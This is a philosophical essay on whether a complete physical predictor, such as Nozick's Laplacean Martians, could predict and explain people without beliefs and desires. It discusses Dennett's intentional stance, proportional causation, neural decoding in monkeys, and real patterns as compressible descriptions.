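# Whether a complete physical predictor of people could do without beliefs and desires

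## The Martian predictors and the objection they pose

People explain and predict one another's behavior by what they believe and want. A woman takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry, and a colleague who has heard that the meeting is now on Tuesday will turn up on Tuesday. Philosophers call this practice belief-desire psychology, or folk psychology, and have long disputed how it relates to the natural sciences. If the laws of physics govern everything a human body does, then a being that knew enough physics could in principle predict each movement and word without ever using the idea of a belief. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett used a story about visitors from Mars to argue that such a being would still lack something. The story depends on his distinction between three "stances", or strategies for predicting what a system will do.

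### One machine from three stances

Dennett often uses the example of a chess-playing computer. Suppose you are playing against it and leave a knight where it could capture it, but the capture would lead to the loss of its rook some moves later. The computer won't take the knight, and you could have predicted this in any of three ways.

From the *physical stance*, you predict a system's behavior using its physical make-up and the laws of physics. To predict what a computer will print, you would measure the state of every component and follow the currents through the circuits. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, called this "a pointless and herculean labor", though one that would work in principle. People mostly reserve the physical stance for breakdowns, which they can't predict from any other stance, such as a computer failing to answer because it has flood water in it.

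From the *design stance* you ignore what the thing is made of and assume that it works as designed. If you had the program, you could predict the declined capture by stepping through the instructions. The parts you consider may be large or small. Dennett mentions strategy-generators and consequence-testers, then multipliers and dividers, then transistors and switches. At every level you assume that each part does its job, and your prediction fails when one of them does not.

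Taking the *intentional stance* means treating the machine as a rational agent, crediting it with the goals of chess and information about the position, and asking what the most reasonable move would be. You might reason that it wants to keep its rook and knows where taking the knight leads, so it will not take the knight. This takes a few seconds and requires no knowledge of the machine's wiring or program. It is riskier than the other methods because it assumes both that the machine is in working order and that its program is good. It also doesn't usually single out one move. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, guessed that perhaps half a dozen of the legal moves in a typical position have anything to be said for them, so the method is useful mostly for ruling out the rest.

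The procedure has the same steps when applied to people. You attribute to the person the beliefs she ought to have, which are mostly the truths that bear on her interests and that her experience has allowed her to learn. You also attribute the desires she ought to have, starting with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. Then you predict that she will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs. False beliefs need a special explanation, which consists largely of true beliefs. For example, a man who wrongly believes that there is a snake on the barstool rightly believes that he is in a bar and that he seems to see a snake. You begin by assuming perfect rationality and revise downward as the evidence requires.

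Dennett was impressed by how much people can predict from beliefs and desires. Suppose the US secretary of state announced that he was a paid agent of the KGB. Nothing like it has happened, yet anyone can predict dozens of consequences. The President would confer with the Cabinet and dismiss the secretary, reporters would write up the news conference, editorials would follow, and readers would write letters about the editorials. No practicable extension of physics or biology would yield these predictions.

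### What it takes to be a believer

In 1971 Dennett claimed only that the intentional stance works as a predictive strategy. He wrote that it made no difference to the calculation whether one called the things ascribed to a chess computer beliefs or "belief-analogues". Ten years later he made the stronger claim that any system whose behaviour is reliably and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense of the word, and that there is nothing more to being one. On this view, to believe that there is milk in the fridge, for example, is to be a system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief. An interpretation here is an assignment of particular beliefs and desires to a particular person.

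This definition places no conditions on what goes on inside the system. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, a critique from 1981, illustrates this with Dennett's example of two robots built to match a woman called Mary. Ruth's internal processes closely model Mary's, while Sally produces the same outputs from the same inputs by a quite different computation. All three are alike from the intentional stance, so the robots believe whatever Mary believes. Stich saw why Dennett would want this result. Dennett thought that our conception of people as responsible agents with dignity depends on the claim that they really have beliefs and desires. Defining belief in terms of predictability protects that claim from discoveries about people's inner workings. If having a belief instead required a particular kind of brain state or a particular program, a laboratory might find that people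 share no such state or program, and so that nobody believes anything.

Stich thought Dennett's position committed him to instrumentalism, the doctrine that beliefs are convenient fictions used in calculation. Dennett had called himself an instrumentalist. Stich reports in *Connectionism, Realism, and realism* that Dennett came to regard calling himself one as a tactical error and said he had been a sort of realist all along. The Martian story tests whether he was entitled to say so.

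The definition is generous enough to include a thermostat, which switches off the boiler when it "believes" that the room is warm enough. Dennett was willing to count it as a believer of the most meagre kind. Little about the device makes its states concern heat, because with different sensors and outlets it could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. If it could also see occupants shivering, use some knowledge of geography, and buy fuel from the cheapest dealer, there would be fewer other jobs it could do. With enough such additions, only one interpretation of its states would fit in practice. People are much further along the same scale, and on Dennett's account there is no point on it at which real belief begins.

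The lectern poses a more serious problem for Dennett's definition of a believer. He observed that the lectern in his lecture room could pass for a perfectly rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. Such an agent would stay put, as the lectern does. If that makes the lectern a believer, then everything is a believer and the definition excludes nothing. Dennett therefore added the condition that the intentional stance must give us predictive power we did not already have. The lectern fails this condition because everyone already knew it would do nothing and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. With people, animals and chess computers, the stance often lets us make predictions that we could not make by any other method.

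The philosopher Mark Richard later argued that the lectern problem remained unsolved. Dennett (1994), in *Get Real*, replied by appealing to the word "voluminously". He held that a single successful prediction counts for very little, but that an observer can produce any number of predictions about people on demand and find that the vast majority do far better than chance. This helps, but volume by itself cannot be enough. One can predict that the lectern will stay put during each minute of the lecture and the following night, and be right every time. Those successes are worthless because they repeat a single success, and because anyone familiar with furniture could already make the prediction. Dennett seems unable to give up the comparison with what we can predict by other means, and the objection starts from that comparison.

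### Nozick's objection

The claim that "we" can get a kind of predictive power by no other method is a claim about creatures with our memory and speed of calculation. An engineer who understands a thermostat doesn't need to think of it as wanting anything. Good engineers do talk about what a space probe is trying to do, but a critic can attribute that to the engineers' own limits. Dennett credits the philosopher Robert Nozick with an extreme version of this objection, in which vastly more intelligent beings arrive from Mars and we are to them as simple thermostats are to clever engineers. The Martians need neither the intentional stance nor the design stance. Where we see brokers, buildings and sell orders on Wall Street, they see clouds of subatomic particles. From these they can predict, days ahead, the ink marks that will appear on the paper tape recording the closing Dow Jones average.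 They predict all of us this way, without ever treating anyone as having beliefs.

The intentional stance adds no predictive power for these Martians. We therefore fail the condition that disqualified the lectern, and are not believers from their standpoint. We would be believers only from the standpoint of observers as limited as ourselves. Dennett seems to have two bad options. He can keep the condition and accept that whether people have beliefs depends on who is observing them, or he can drop it and count the lectern as a believer too.

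Dennett denied that something could be a believer for one observer but not for a cleverer one. He wrote that we are free to choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that whether it would succeed is a perfectly objective matter. That is true, but it isn't enough for his argument, because the stance would also succeed with the lectern. He has to find something about people that lecterns lack, and that is there for the Martians too although they overlook it by considering only particles, and he proposed a pattern in human behaviour.

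### Laplacean and neural predictors

Nozick's Martians are an idealisation, and much depends on how much of the idealisation we keep. Dennett calls them Laplacean after Pierre-Simon Laplace, the French mathematician who imagined an intellect that could compute the entire future of the universe. Here, a *Laplacean predictor* works from the exact microphysical state of everything and the laws of physics, and its calculations take no time or resources. Dennett dismisses quantum indeterminacy as a minor complication, so the story leaves it out.

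A *neural predictor* is a finite system that predicts a person from a detailed model of her brain. An artificial intelligence that forecast people by simulating their neurons would be a neural predictor however intelligent it was, because intelligence would not give it the position of every particle. A neural predictor differs from a Laplacean one in more than scale, because its model leaves out most of the physics. A single value for a neuron's firing rate, for example, covers an astronomical number of different arrangements of ions. Somebody, or some training process, has to decide which differences to leave out. Dennett imagines two brains, Tweedledum's and Tweedledee's, that always do the same thing except that they use potassium slightly differently to regulate the signals along their nerve fibres. He says this difference is too fine to matter to psychology. A Laplacean predictor tracks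 it anyway, but a neural predictor may well leave it out, and will then have begun to sort physical differences by whether they matter to what the person does.

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) notes that predictions from the physical stance overrule those from the design stance, which overrule those from the intentional stance, but that the more powerful stances are less portable and require more computation, usually to an impractical degree. Ease of prediction is therefore a reason for a neural predictor to use beliefs and desires, but not for the Martians, who don't face these limits. The paper also refers to descending to the neurophysiological "bit map", a point-by-point listing with nothing summarised. A complete record of neural activity may be such a listing for a psychologist, but for a physicist it is a drastic summary.

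A neural predictor also needs to know what will reach the brain from outside. A perfect model of Mrs Smith's brain is not enough to predict whether her telephone will ring at six, because that depends on somebody else's brain and on the telephone network. The Laplacean predictor has all of this in its initial data, but the neural predictor must also model the surroundings, and other people are a large part of them. The neural predictor's vocabulary also may not be purely physical. Neurophysiologists who describe nerve cells as transmitting information are, in Dennett's phrase, borrowing "Intentional capital", since a message presupposes something that can read it. A neural model can avoid this if it uses only voltages and chemistry, so the problem concerns how people describe such models and does not prove that the models contain beliefs.

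### Four senses of "dispensable"

Whether the Martians could do without beliefs and desires depends on what they would need them for. Beliefs and desires are *predictively dispensable* if one can forecast behaviour without them. They are *explanatorily dispensable* if one can say, without them, why the behaviour occurred and what would have changed it. They are *ontologically dispensable* if a complete list of what exists would not include them. They are *practically dispensable* if, without them, one can reason, talk with people, and treat people as they should be treated.

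On one view, beliefs and desires are ontologically dispensable but practically indispensable. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote a 1987 passage in which Dennett sketches an emerging consensus that, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs or desires, although talk of them is "practically indispensable". The phrase comes from W. V. Quine. As Dennett (1988) recalls in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, Quine accepted belief-desire talk in daily life but doubted that one could make real science out of it directly. The reverse is equally possible. Dennett points out that some enormous list of subatomic conditions would predict exactly as much as the phrase "is a herbivore" does, yet nobody concludes that there are no herbivores.

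Nozick's objection directly concerns predictive dispensability. It stipulates that a Laplacean predictor could predict people without appealing to beliefs and desires, and Dennett concedes this. The conclusion it threatens is ontological, and the two are connected by Dennett's own definition, which makes being a believer a matter of predictability and, to exclude the lectern, requires predictability that is not available otherwise. This connection looks weak, because predictive dispensability depends on the predictor and its resources, while a complete list of what exists is the same for Martians and brokers. The story does not address the explanatory and practical senses of dispensability, such as whether the Martians could explain why a broker bought or what they would need to hold a conversation with him.

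The main answers, which Dennett compared in 1991, disagree about what, if anything, the Martians miss. Dennett's own view, which he calls mild realism, is that beliefs and desires belong to a real pattern in what people do, whether or not the brain contains a matching pattern. He defends it with the case of a stockbroker whose order could have taken countless other physical forms, and with a contest in which an Earthling matches a Martian's forecast using far less information. Jerry Fodor's stronger realism holds that beliefs are structures in the brain, written in an inner "language of thought". Paul Churchland's eliminative materialism denies that beliefs and desires exist. He expects neuroscience to find a pattern so much better that people will give up the old one, except perhaps in daily life.

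## Dennett's first reply: what could have been different without changing the outcome

To answer Nozick's objection, Dennett needed a fact about people that does not depend on how clever the observer is. He looked for it in what would have happened if things had gone a little differently. Suppose the Martians watch a stockbroker decide to order 500 shares of General Motors. They correctly predict every movement of his fingers as he dials and every vibration of his vocal cords as he speaks. But the market would have carried on the same way if he had dialled with his other hand or worded the order differently, or if another broker had placed it. Dennett argues that Martians who don't see this have missed a real pattern, however accurate their predictions are.

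Dennett compares the broker's order to a spark plug. He says that someone could know the exact shape and composition of the plug in one engine and still not understand what an internal combustion engine is, if they didn't know that various other devices would fit the same socket and leave the engine running as before. Similarly, anything that counts as an order for 500 shares of General Motors would play the same role in society as the broker's actual order.

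As it stands, the example supports a claim about orders, not beliefs. If a clerk who meant to buy Ford typed the wrong code, the market would respond in much the same way, even though nobody wanted the shares. Dennett brings in beliefs and desires through what he calls "societal pivot points", where what people do depends on whether they believe or want a particular thing, and not on any of the countless other ways they are alike or different. The broker is at such a point before he picks up the telephone. If he thinks the shares will rise and wants the profit, he buys, whether he is tall or short and whether he got the idea from a newspaper or from his brother-in-law.

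Pivot points also let Dennett exclude the lectern without mentioning anyone's powers of prediction. Nothing we could do to the lectern would count as persuading it that the centre of the civilised world had moved, so its supposed belief never makes a difference to what it does. The broker's belief does make a difference, and would even if nobody were trying to predict him. Dennett stated the idea in a few sentences, but philosophers who study causal explanation have worked out similar ideas in detail.

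### Causes that are too specific

In 1992 the philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed that a good causal explanation cites a cause "proportional" to its effect. Roughly, the cause should include enough to bring about the effect and nothing superfluous. *Proportionality* (2021) retells his example of Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck only at red targets. When Sophie pecks at a scarlet target, one could say that its red colour caused her to peck, or that its scarlet colour did. The explanation that cites scarlet is too specific, because it leaves out that she would have pecked at any other shade of red.

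Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, gives Yablo's exact definition, which tests whether a cause is too specific or too general. A property is too specific if the effect would still have occurred without it, as long as the thing had some more general property. Scarlet is too specific, since a target that was red but not scarlet would still have made Sophie peck. A property is too general if the effect might not have occurred had the property taken some other specific form. Being coloured is too general, since a coloured target might have been blue, and Sophie might then not have pecked. Red is neither too specific nor too general.

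The same tests apply to descriptions of what the broker did. A description of his exact movements is too specific, because he could have placed the same order with different movements. "He made a telephone call" is too general, because a call to his dentist would also fit that description. "He ordered 500 shares of General Motors" is about right for explaining what happened on the market.

It is less clear that Yablo's definition applies to beliefs, because it requires a belief to stand to the underlying brain state as red stands to scarlet. *Crimson brain, red mind* denies that the two relations are alike. Different shades of one colour exclude each other, for example, and the paper argues that physical states and the mental states that depend on them do not meet this requirement. Philosophers also disagree about whether an overly specific causal claim is false or merely uninformative. According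 to *Proportionality*, Yablo held that the claim about scarlet is false in Sophie's case. Woodward counts it as true, because changing the target from scarlet to blue would have stopped the pecking, but he thinks it leaves out part of what the pecking depends on.

Dennett needs only Woodward's weaker verdict. On that view, the Martians' account of the broker is true but leaves something out. If overly specific causal claims were instead false, the Martians would be wrong to say that the broker's finger movements led to the purchase, which is hard to believe. *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality* argues more generally that theories of causation go wrong when they require causes to be proportional, and that such theories cannot secure a causal role for the mind.

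### Detail that stops making a difference

Woodward replaces talk of general and specific properties with talk of variables, so his version does not require beliefs and brain states to be related like colours and shades. He calls the central idea conditional irrelevance. Let *E* be the outcome, *X* a coarse variable such as what the broker believes, and *Y* the fine physical detail. An intervention is a change that someone or something makes to one of these from outside. *Y* is irrelevant to *E* conditional on *X* if three things hold:

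- some interventions on *X* change *E*;
- some interventions on *Y* change *E*;
- once *X* has a fixed value, no intervention on *Y* that is compatible with that value changes *E*.

If we write the outcome as *E* = *f*(*x*, *y*), the last condition requires that *f*(*x*, *y*) = *f*(*x*, *y*′) for every *y* and *y*′ compatible with *x*. Physical detail still affects the outcome, since changing enough of it would change the broker's mind, but it does so only through the belief. This is stronger than requiring that several brain states can underlie the same belief, because every brain state compatible with the belief must lead to the same outcome.

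Gases come close to meeting this requirement. Once the temperature, pressure and volume are fixed, nearly all arrangements of the molecules lead to the same large-scale behaviour, and the exceptions have probability zero. Woodward quotes the physicists Goldenfeld and Kadanoff, who say that if nature did not work like this, we would have to model quarks to model a bulldozer. How far a system behaves this way is a fact about the system that we cannot change by describing it more coarsely.

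Pivot points would be cases of conditional irrelevance in which the coarse variable is a belief or a desire. Dennett's claim that nothing else makes a difference at such points is surely too strong. Two brokers may have the same belief and desire, yet one may fail to place the order because he is drunk. Woodward thinks it plausible that neurobiological facts often matter even when the psychological facts are fixed, and that the better explanation then includes both. Dennett grants that nobody is immune to fatigue or malfunction. A more defensible claim is that most physical detail makes no difference under normal conditions. *Autonomy generalised*, which builds on Woodward's account, allows for this partial independence, in which only some lower-level details matter.

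How much detail matters also depends on which outcome we want to explain. Dennett admits that we can't use the intentional stance to predict the exact words of a politician's speech, though we may be able to use it to predict with great confidence that he will side with the unions against his party. Many more details of his brain state, in addition to his beliefs and desires, matter for explaining his exact words than for explaining which side he takes.

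### Reading an intended reach from a monkey's brain

Experiments on monkeys are a simple neural case in which to look for conditional irrelevance. In *Cognitive Control Signals for Neural Prosthetics*, Musallam, Corneil and colleagues (2004) worked with three monkeys. They wanted to help paralysed patients by reading the goal of a movement from the brain, whereas most earlier devices had relied on signals from the motor cortex, which controls the limb. Richard Andersen, one of the researchers, explains in Caltech's *Neuroscientists Demonstrate New Way to Control Prosthetic Device with Brain Signals* that a monkey would think about reaching to a place on a screen without actually reaching. A computer worked out the intended place from the activity of neurons in movement-planning areas and put a cursor there. The monkeys got better at this over several weeks. At the same time as the goal, the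 researchers could read how much the monkey valued the reward it expected, which varied with the kind of drink, its size and its probability.

Shenoy (2003) describes a computational study of recordings made while rhesus monkeys planned arm movements. The decoder estimated the direction of the movement from activity in the posterior parietal cortex, one of the planning areas, and its performance exceeded 90% with as few as 40 neurons. To see how much variation such a decoder can ignore, suppose that each of 40 neurons could fire between zero and nine times during planning. The decoder would then sort 10⁴⁰ possible sets of counts by direction.

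There is good evidence that these signals reflect what the monkey is about to do, and not just what it is attending to. A monkey planning to reach for a target probably also attends to it, but an experiment reported in *Coding of intention in the posterior parietal cortex* (1997) separates the two. Monkeys remembered a single location and planned either to reach for it or to move their eyes to it. For most neurons, activity before the movement depended on which movement the monkey was planning. In *Movement Intention Is Better Predicted than Attention in the Posterior Parietal Cortex*, Quian Quiroga, Snyder and colleagues (2006) later decoded single trials from two monkeys. They predicted the location of a target significantly less well than they predicted the monkey's plan to move to that same location. However, a plan to reach somewhere is much simpler than a belief about General Motors.

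Now let *X* be the decoded goal, *Y* the full pattern of firing and *E* the final position of the cursor in the 2004 experiment. Once the decoded goal is fixed, further differences in the firing don't affect where the cursor goes, but only because the researchers built the apparatus so that the neurons could move the cursor solely through the decoded goal. Whether the same holds for the monkey's own arm is an open question that decoding alone can't answer. To find out, an experimenter would have to change the pattern of firing while leaving the intended goal unchanged, and see whether the arm still went to the same place.

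The goal of a movement is clearly not enough to explain some outcomes, such as the curve a hand follows. Hauschild, Mulliken and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive signals for brain–machine interfaces in posterior parietal cortex include continuous 3D*, found that the posterior parietal cortex also carries continuous commands for a movement's path through space. Woodward mentions a similar choice between explanations that cite how fast neurons fire and those that cite finer facts, such as the timing of the firing. Both are neural explanations, so an argument from proportionality can favour a coarse description of the brain without favouring one in terms of beliefs. In the monkey studies, the reason for calling the coarse variable an intention is that it groups patterns of firing by the place the monkey is planning to reach.

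### What unites the cases

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett tried to say when such a grouping justifies talk of beliefs and desires. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), he begins by asking why we shouldn't always prefer a chemical explanation of what an animal does, since chemistry is more general and precise. One answer is that we often don't know the chemistry, and another is that we are free to describe the animal however we like. Bennett thought that Dennett relied on both of these at times but needed a better answer, namely that explanations in terms of beliefs and desires unite episodes that chemistry leaves unconnected. He proposed that we are entitled to use such explanations only when they do this, and called the requirement the unity condition.

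An animal might wave its tentacles and bring them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. A single kind of stimulus produces a single kind of movement, so beliefs and desires have nothing to unite. Another animal might get food in many different ways, in response to sights, sounds and smells that have no sensory feature in common. Its circumstances are alike in that it can do something to get food, and its movements are alike in that they get it food. According to Bennett, nothing unites the circumstances or the movements unless we mention getting food. That is why we may say that the animal wants food and thinks that what it is doing will get it some.

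Bennett adjusts the condition to allow for animals' mistakes, such as chasing something that merely looks like prey. We compare the animal's situation with ones that would seem similar to its senses but in which food was available. If the movement would probably have brought food in those situations, it belongs in the same group as the others. A purely chemical grouping has no obvious place for this distinction between getting it right and getting it wrong.

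For a human example, suppose that a restaurant in New York puts out a sign reading "Free Lunch" and a restaurant in Tokyo puts out one that says the same in Japanese. Both draw a crowd. The signs reflect different patterns of light, and people walk, drive or take the train to the restaurants by different routes. But in both cities, people who could read the sign came to believe that they could eat for nothing, and wanted to. If the signs had been swapped, most passers-by would have walked past, although the two patterns of light would have been the same.

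The unity condition excludes the thermostat, which Dennett had let in, because a thermostat reacts in one way to one kind of input and the simpler explanation already covers everything it does. Bennett's condition is therefore stricter than Dennett's definition, and it depends on how the behaviour is organised rather than on what an observer happens to be able to predict. But it supports a weaker conclusion than the one Bennett draws. "Getting food" is not yet a psychological notion, since a biologist can describe an animal as getting food without saying that it wants or thinks anything. The unity condition shows that we need some description beyond chemistry, and most of the argument for a psychological description depends on the animal's errors.

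### Martians who know every what-if

This reply seems to overlook that the Martians can compute what would have happened as easily as what will happen. They can alter the broker's initial state in any way they like, run the laws of physics forward and look at the market. So they can find out that other finger movements would have served just as well, which Dennett complained they might not see. Woodward quotes the philosopher Weslake, who argues that if the world is wholly physical, a complete physical explanation contains the answer to every what-if question about anything physically possible. Woodward agrees that it leaves out none of these answers.

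Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, turns a similar point against Woodward's whole approach. She argues that if explanations are better when they tell us more about what an outcome depends on, then explanations in terms of anger or interest rates will always be worse than microscopic ones, which include more of the features the outcome depends on. Woodward replies that once the coarse facts are fixed, the outcome may not depend on most of those features. He adds that an explanation has to show what the outcome depends on. The physicist Richard Feynman said in the mid-1950s that he did not understand why superconductivity occurred, although he had helped to create the theory of electrons from which it presumably follows. He lacked a derivation that showed what superconductivity depends on, and Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer later won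 a Nobel Prize for providing one.

That is a good defence of economics and psychology as human beings practise them, but it doesn't help against the Martians. They can carry out the derivation, and Woodward allows that a derivation may count as displayed even if no human being could follow it. The Martians' result would resemble a table he describes for the pigeon, which lists every shade of every colour and gives "peck" or "no peck" for each, without using the word "red". Woodward considers the table needlessly detailed, but thinks it captures how pecking depends on colour just as well as "red" does. He claims only that higher-level explanations are no worse, and does not think they would be better for someone who could produce both. On his account, Martians with a complete table for the broker can explain the purchase.

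The Martians' table covers every physically possible variation, so no case could be new to them. This means we can't argue that they lack the concept uniting the table's entries on the ground that a concept, unlike a list, can be applied to new cases. That argument would work against someone who had just a list of the orders brokers have placed so far.

A more promising difference is that the Martians must decide what counts as the same outcome before they can draw up the table. If the broker dials with his other hand, air molecules end up in different places, so strictly speaking every variation changes the outcome. Other movements count as substitutes only once somebody has specified an outcome such as "the market carries on as before", and the laws of physics do not single out that outcome. The Martians could reply that they will draw up a table for every possible way of grouping outcomes,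 since by stipulation they have the time. The table we care about would be among them, along with an astronomical number of useless ones, but nothing so far gives the Martians a reason to select it. Dennett's second reply offers a reason, which is that the right groupings allow a far shorter description of what people do.

The tables are also connected to one another. If you persuaded the broker that General Motors was about to go bankrupt, you would stop him from placing the order, whether by telephone, letter or messenger, and you would change what he tells his brother over dinner and what he does with his own shares. You would not prevent the clerk's typing error, though a table that concerns only the market would include both the error and the broker's order. Franklin-Hall illustrates the problem with such mixed lists using a pigeon that pecks when it sees red, when someone tickles its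 chin or when someone stimulates its cerebellum. An explanation that treats these as one cause tells us very little about any particular peck. Woodward answers that they are separate causes because you can interfere with them separately. For instance, blindfolding the pigeon stops it responding to red but not to tickling. By the same standard, the broker's belief is a single cause of many things he does, and the clerk's error is a separate cause.

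The Martians can work all this out too. If they notice that one change in the broker would alter so many outcomes together, and introduce a variable for it, that variable will serve many of the same purposes as the concept of belief, whatever they call it. If they never notice, they will have missed the pattern despite having every entry in every table. Either way, Dennett is right that there is a pattern to miss. A critic may say that the Martians' variable is not yet a belief, since beliefs are about things and can be true or false, and a variable that merely sorts brains by their effects may have neither feature. This objection concerns how rich the concept of belief is and does not cast doubt on the pattern.

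Dennett's first reply is therefore a stronger argument that the pattern is real than that the Martians need it to explain what people do. It is an objective fact that so many different movements would have had the same effect, and the Martians' own physics would confirm it. The reply therefore counts against the conclusion that beliefs exist only from a limited observer's point of view. But it does not show that a Laplacean predictor needs beliefs to explain actions, since it could trace why this broker bought these shares and what would have stopped him. Even Bennett grants that physical science can explain each episode, taken singly, in a deeper and broader way.

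A neural predictor is more limited because it can't work through every variation in the broker's brain. To explain the purchase and not just the movement of his fingers, it needs a variable that stays the same across the many ways he might have placed the order. Dennett's reply doesn't require that variable to be a belief. It could be a grouping of neural states like the one in the monkey studies, which a neuroscientist might define without psychological terms.

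## Dennett's second reply: prediction from far less information

Dennett's second reply to Nozick is that an observer who groups events by what people order, say and believe can predict a great deal from very little information.

Dennett imagines a contest in which a Martian and an Earthling predict the same events. They watch the telephone ring in Mrs Gardner's kitchen and hear her side of the conversation. Someone she calls "dear" is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks him to pick up some wine on the way. The Earthling predicts that a large metal vehicle with rubber tyres will soon stop in the drive, and that two human beings will get out, one of them carrying a bottle of alcoholic liquid in a paper bag.

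The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after an enormous calculation. It has to work out, for instance, that the car will slow down at a junction five miles from the house and so avoid another vehicle, whose path it has also calculated. As far as the Martian can tell, the Earthling knows none of this. Dennett says that the Earthling's success would look like magic to a Martian who lacked the intentional stance, because such a Martian could not see how the Earthling knew that the person who got out to buy the bottle would get back into the car.

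The Earthling can predict from far less information because the caller's plan would still work despite most of the things that might happen on the way. If the first shop is shut, he will try another, and if there are roadworks, he will take a different route. Each of these changes sends the particles somewhere else and forces the Martian to redo its calculation, but the Earthling's prediction stays the same. That prediction could still fail, since the car might break down. The contest alone also doesn't show that the pattern has to be one of beliefs and desires, because you can foresee that a rolling rock will end up at the bottom of a hill without following its bounces.

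The Earthling also knows much more than it heard on the telephone. It understands English and knows about cars, shops and dinner guests. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, uses a standard formula that takes account of such background knowledge. If *M* is a model and *D* is the data, the total length of a description is

*L*(*M*) + *L*(*D* | *M*),

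where the first term is the number of bits needed to state the model and the second is the number needed to state the data once you have the model. For a single telephone call, the first term would be so large that the Earthling would have little to boast about. But the same knowledge serves for the next call, and for millions of conversations in other kitchens, so its cost per prediction becomes very small. The Earthling's real advantage therefore appears over a long series of predictions.

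### Patterns as shorter descriptions

Ten years after the Gardner story, Dennett gave a general account of how such an advantage bears on what is real. He printed six rectangular frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. A simple program produced them all by printing ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, which makes five black bars. He then added different amounts of random noise to the frames, so that the bars are almost perfect in one, speckled in others, and invisible in the last.

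To send someone a frame, you could say whether each dot is black or white. This description, the bit map, takes 900 bits. You could also state the rule for the bars and list the dots that break it. Dennett holds that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone can find that description. He takes the idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a random series as one with no description appreciably shorter than the series itself.

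Dennett doesn't say how much shorter the descriptions of his frames are, but one can calculate it. If you identify each exception by its number, each costs about ten bits, so a frame with 90 wrong dots would already use up the full 900 bits. A better code exploits the fact that you know roughly how common the exceptions are. Suppose that the noise reverses each dot independently with probability *p*. An ideal code for the exceptions then needs on average 900 × *H*(*p*) bits, where

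*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

| Noise | Bits for the exceptions | Saving, before the cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 730 | 170 |
| 50% | 900 | 0 |

The rule is short, so the bars are a real pattern even when a quarter of the dots are wrong. When half are wrong, the rule is useless, because each dot is as likely to break it as to follow it. Dennett accepts that the bars are then no longer there, even though the same program printed the frame.

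You couldn't shorten the message just by naming the frames "A" to "F" and sending a single letter, because the person at the other end would need a code that worked for any frame you might send. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames, so most of their names would have to be about 900 bits long.

This definition gives Dennett much of what he needs against Nozick, because whether a shorter description exists does not depend on how clever the observer is. If you converted one of the noisier frames into hexadecimal digits, few people would notice any regularity, but the short description would still exist. The definition also doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the pattern. Gładziejewski points out that no procedure can compute the length of the shortest description of an arbitrary string. You may happen to find a short description, but in general you can't prove that no shorter one exists.

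### Trading accuracy for simplicity

More than one pattern in the same data can be real. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones bets on the simple bars and allows for a high error rate. Brown has noticed some regularity in what Jones treats as noise, and his more complicated rule is wrong only 5% of the time. Brown says his pattern is more real than Jones's. Jones answers that he makes just as much money with far less work, and that he would be broke if his pattern were an illusion.

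Suppose Jones's rule is wrong about a quarter of the dots in a 900-dot frame. Listing his exceptions then takes 730 bits, while listing Brown's takes about 258. Brown's whole description is therefore shorter if Brown's rule is less than about 470 bits longer than Jones's. But Brown won't necessarily make more money, because Jones can place many bets in the time Brown takes to work out one.

Scientists are often in Brown's position. Astronomers who recorded the spectra of stars from the ground used to ignore the lines caused by ozone in the Earth's atmosphere. McAllister (2026) recounts in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* that R. Elizabeth Griffin later used those recordings to find out how ozone levels had changed during the twentieth century. She found a second pattern in what the astronomers had treated as noise, and the first pattern remained as good as before.

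Dennett thinks there may be no fact about which bettor is right, and that two interpretations of one person can be rivals in the same way. Cosma Shalizi disputes part of this in a note for The Bactra Review. Dennett discusses single frames, but one can also model the random process that keeps producing them. For such processes, Shalizi and James Crutchfield proved that there is essentially only one smallest model that predicts as well as the data allow. If Brown had that model, he would have good reason to call it the best. This weakens Dennett's case for tolerating rivals, though Jones might still do better with his own rule if he had little time or memory.

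Like Jones's rule, belief-desire psychology treats some events as noise, such as a slip of the tongue or a sudden loss of concentration. A neural predictor might predict both and so be more accurate, but that would not show that the pattern Jones relies on was never there.

### A chess player made of dots

Dennett's next example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a world in which anyone can be a small-scale Laplacean predictor. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each of which is on or off. Each cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is. If three are on, the cell will be on at the next step, and if any other number are on, it will be off. There are no other rules and no randomness, so you can predict every later state exactly.

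Some arrangements of cells keep their shape or repeat. A "glider" is a group of five cells that recreates itself a little further along the diagonal every four steps. An "eater" can destroy a glider in four steps and then repair itself. Once you know about gliders and eaters, you can predict roughly what will happen without applying the rule to each cell. The predictions can fail because stray debris may hit and break a glider.

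One can in principle build a universal computer, which can run any program, from such parts. William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing machine containing one would occupy about 10¹³ cells. On a screen with cells a millimetre wide, it would be about three kilometres across, and a viewer far enough away to see all of it could not make out the gliders. Dennett imagines such a machine playing chess against itself. An observer who suspected nothing would see a shimmering cloud of dots, but one who knew which streams of gliders stood for which moves could look for white's best move and then predict the next stream to come out of the cloud.

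Dennett calls the saving stupendous. By his figures, the alternative is to follow a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. With 10¹³ cells and 300,000 steps, that means applying the rule 3 × 10¹⁸ times to learn what a fair chess player could guess in a minute.

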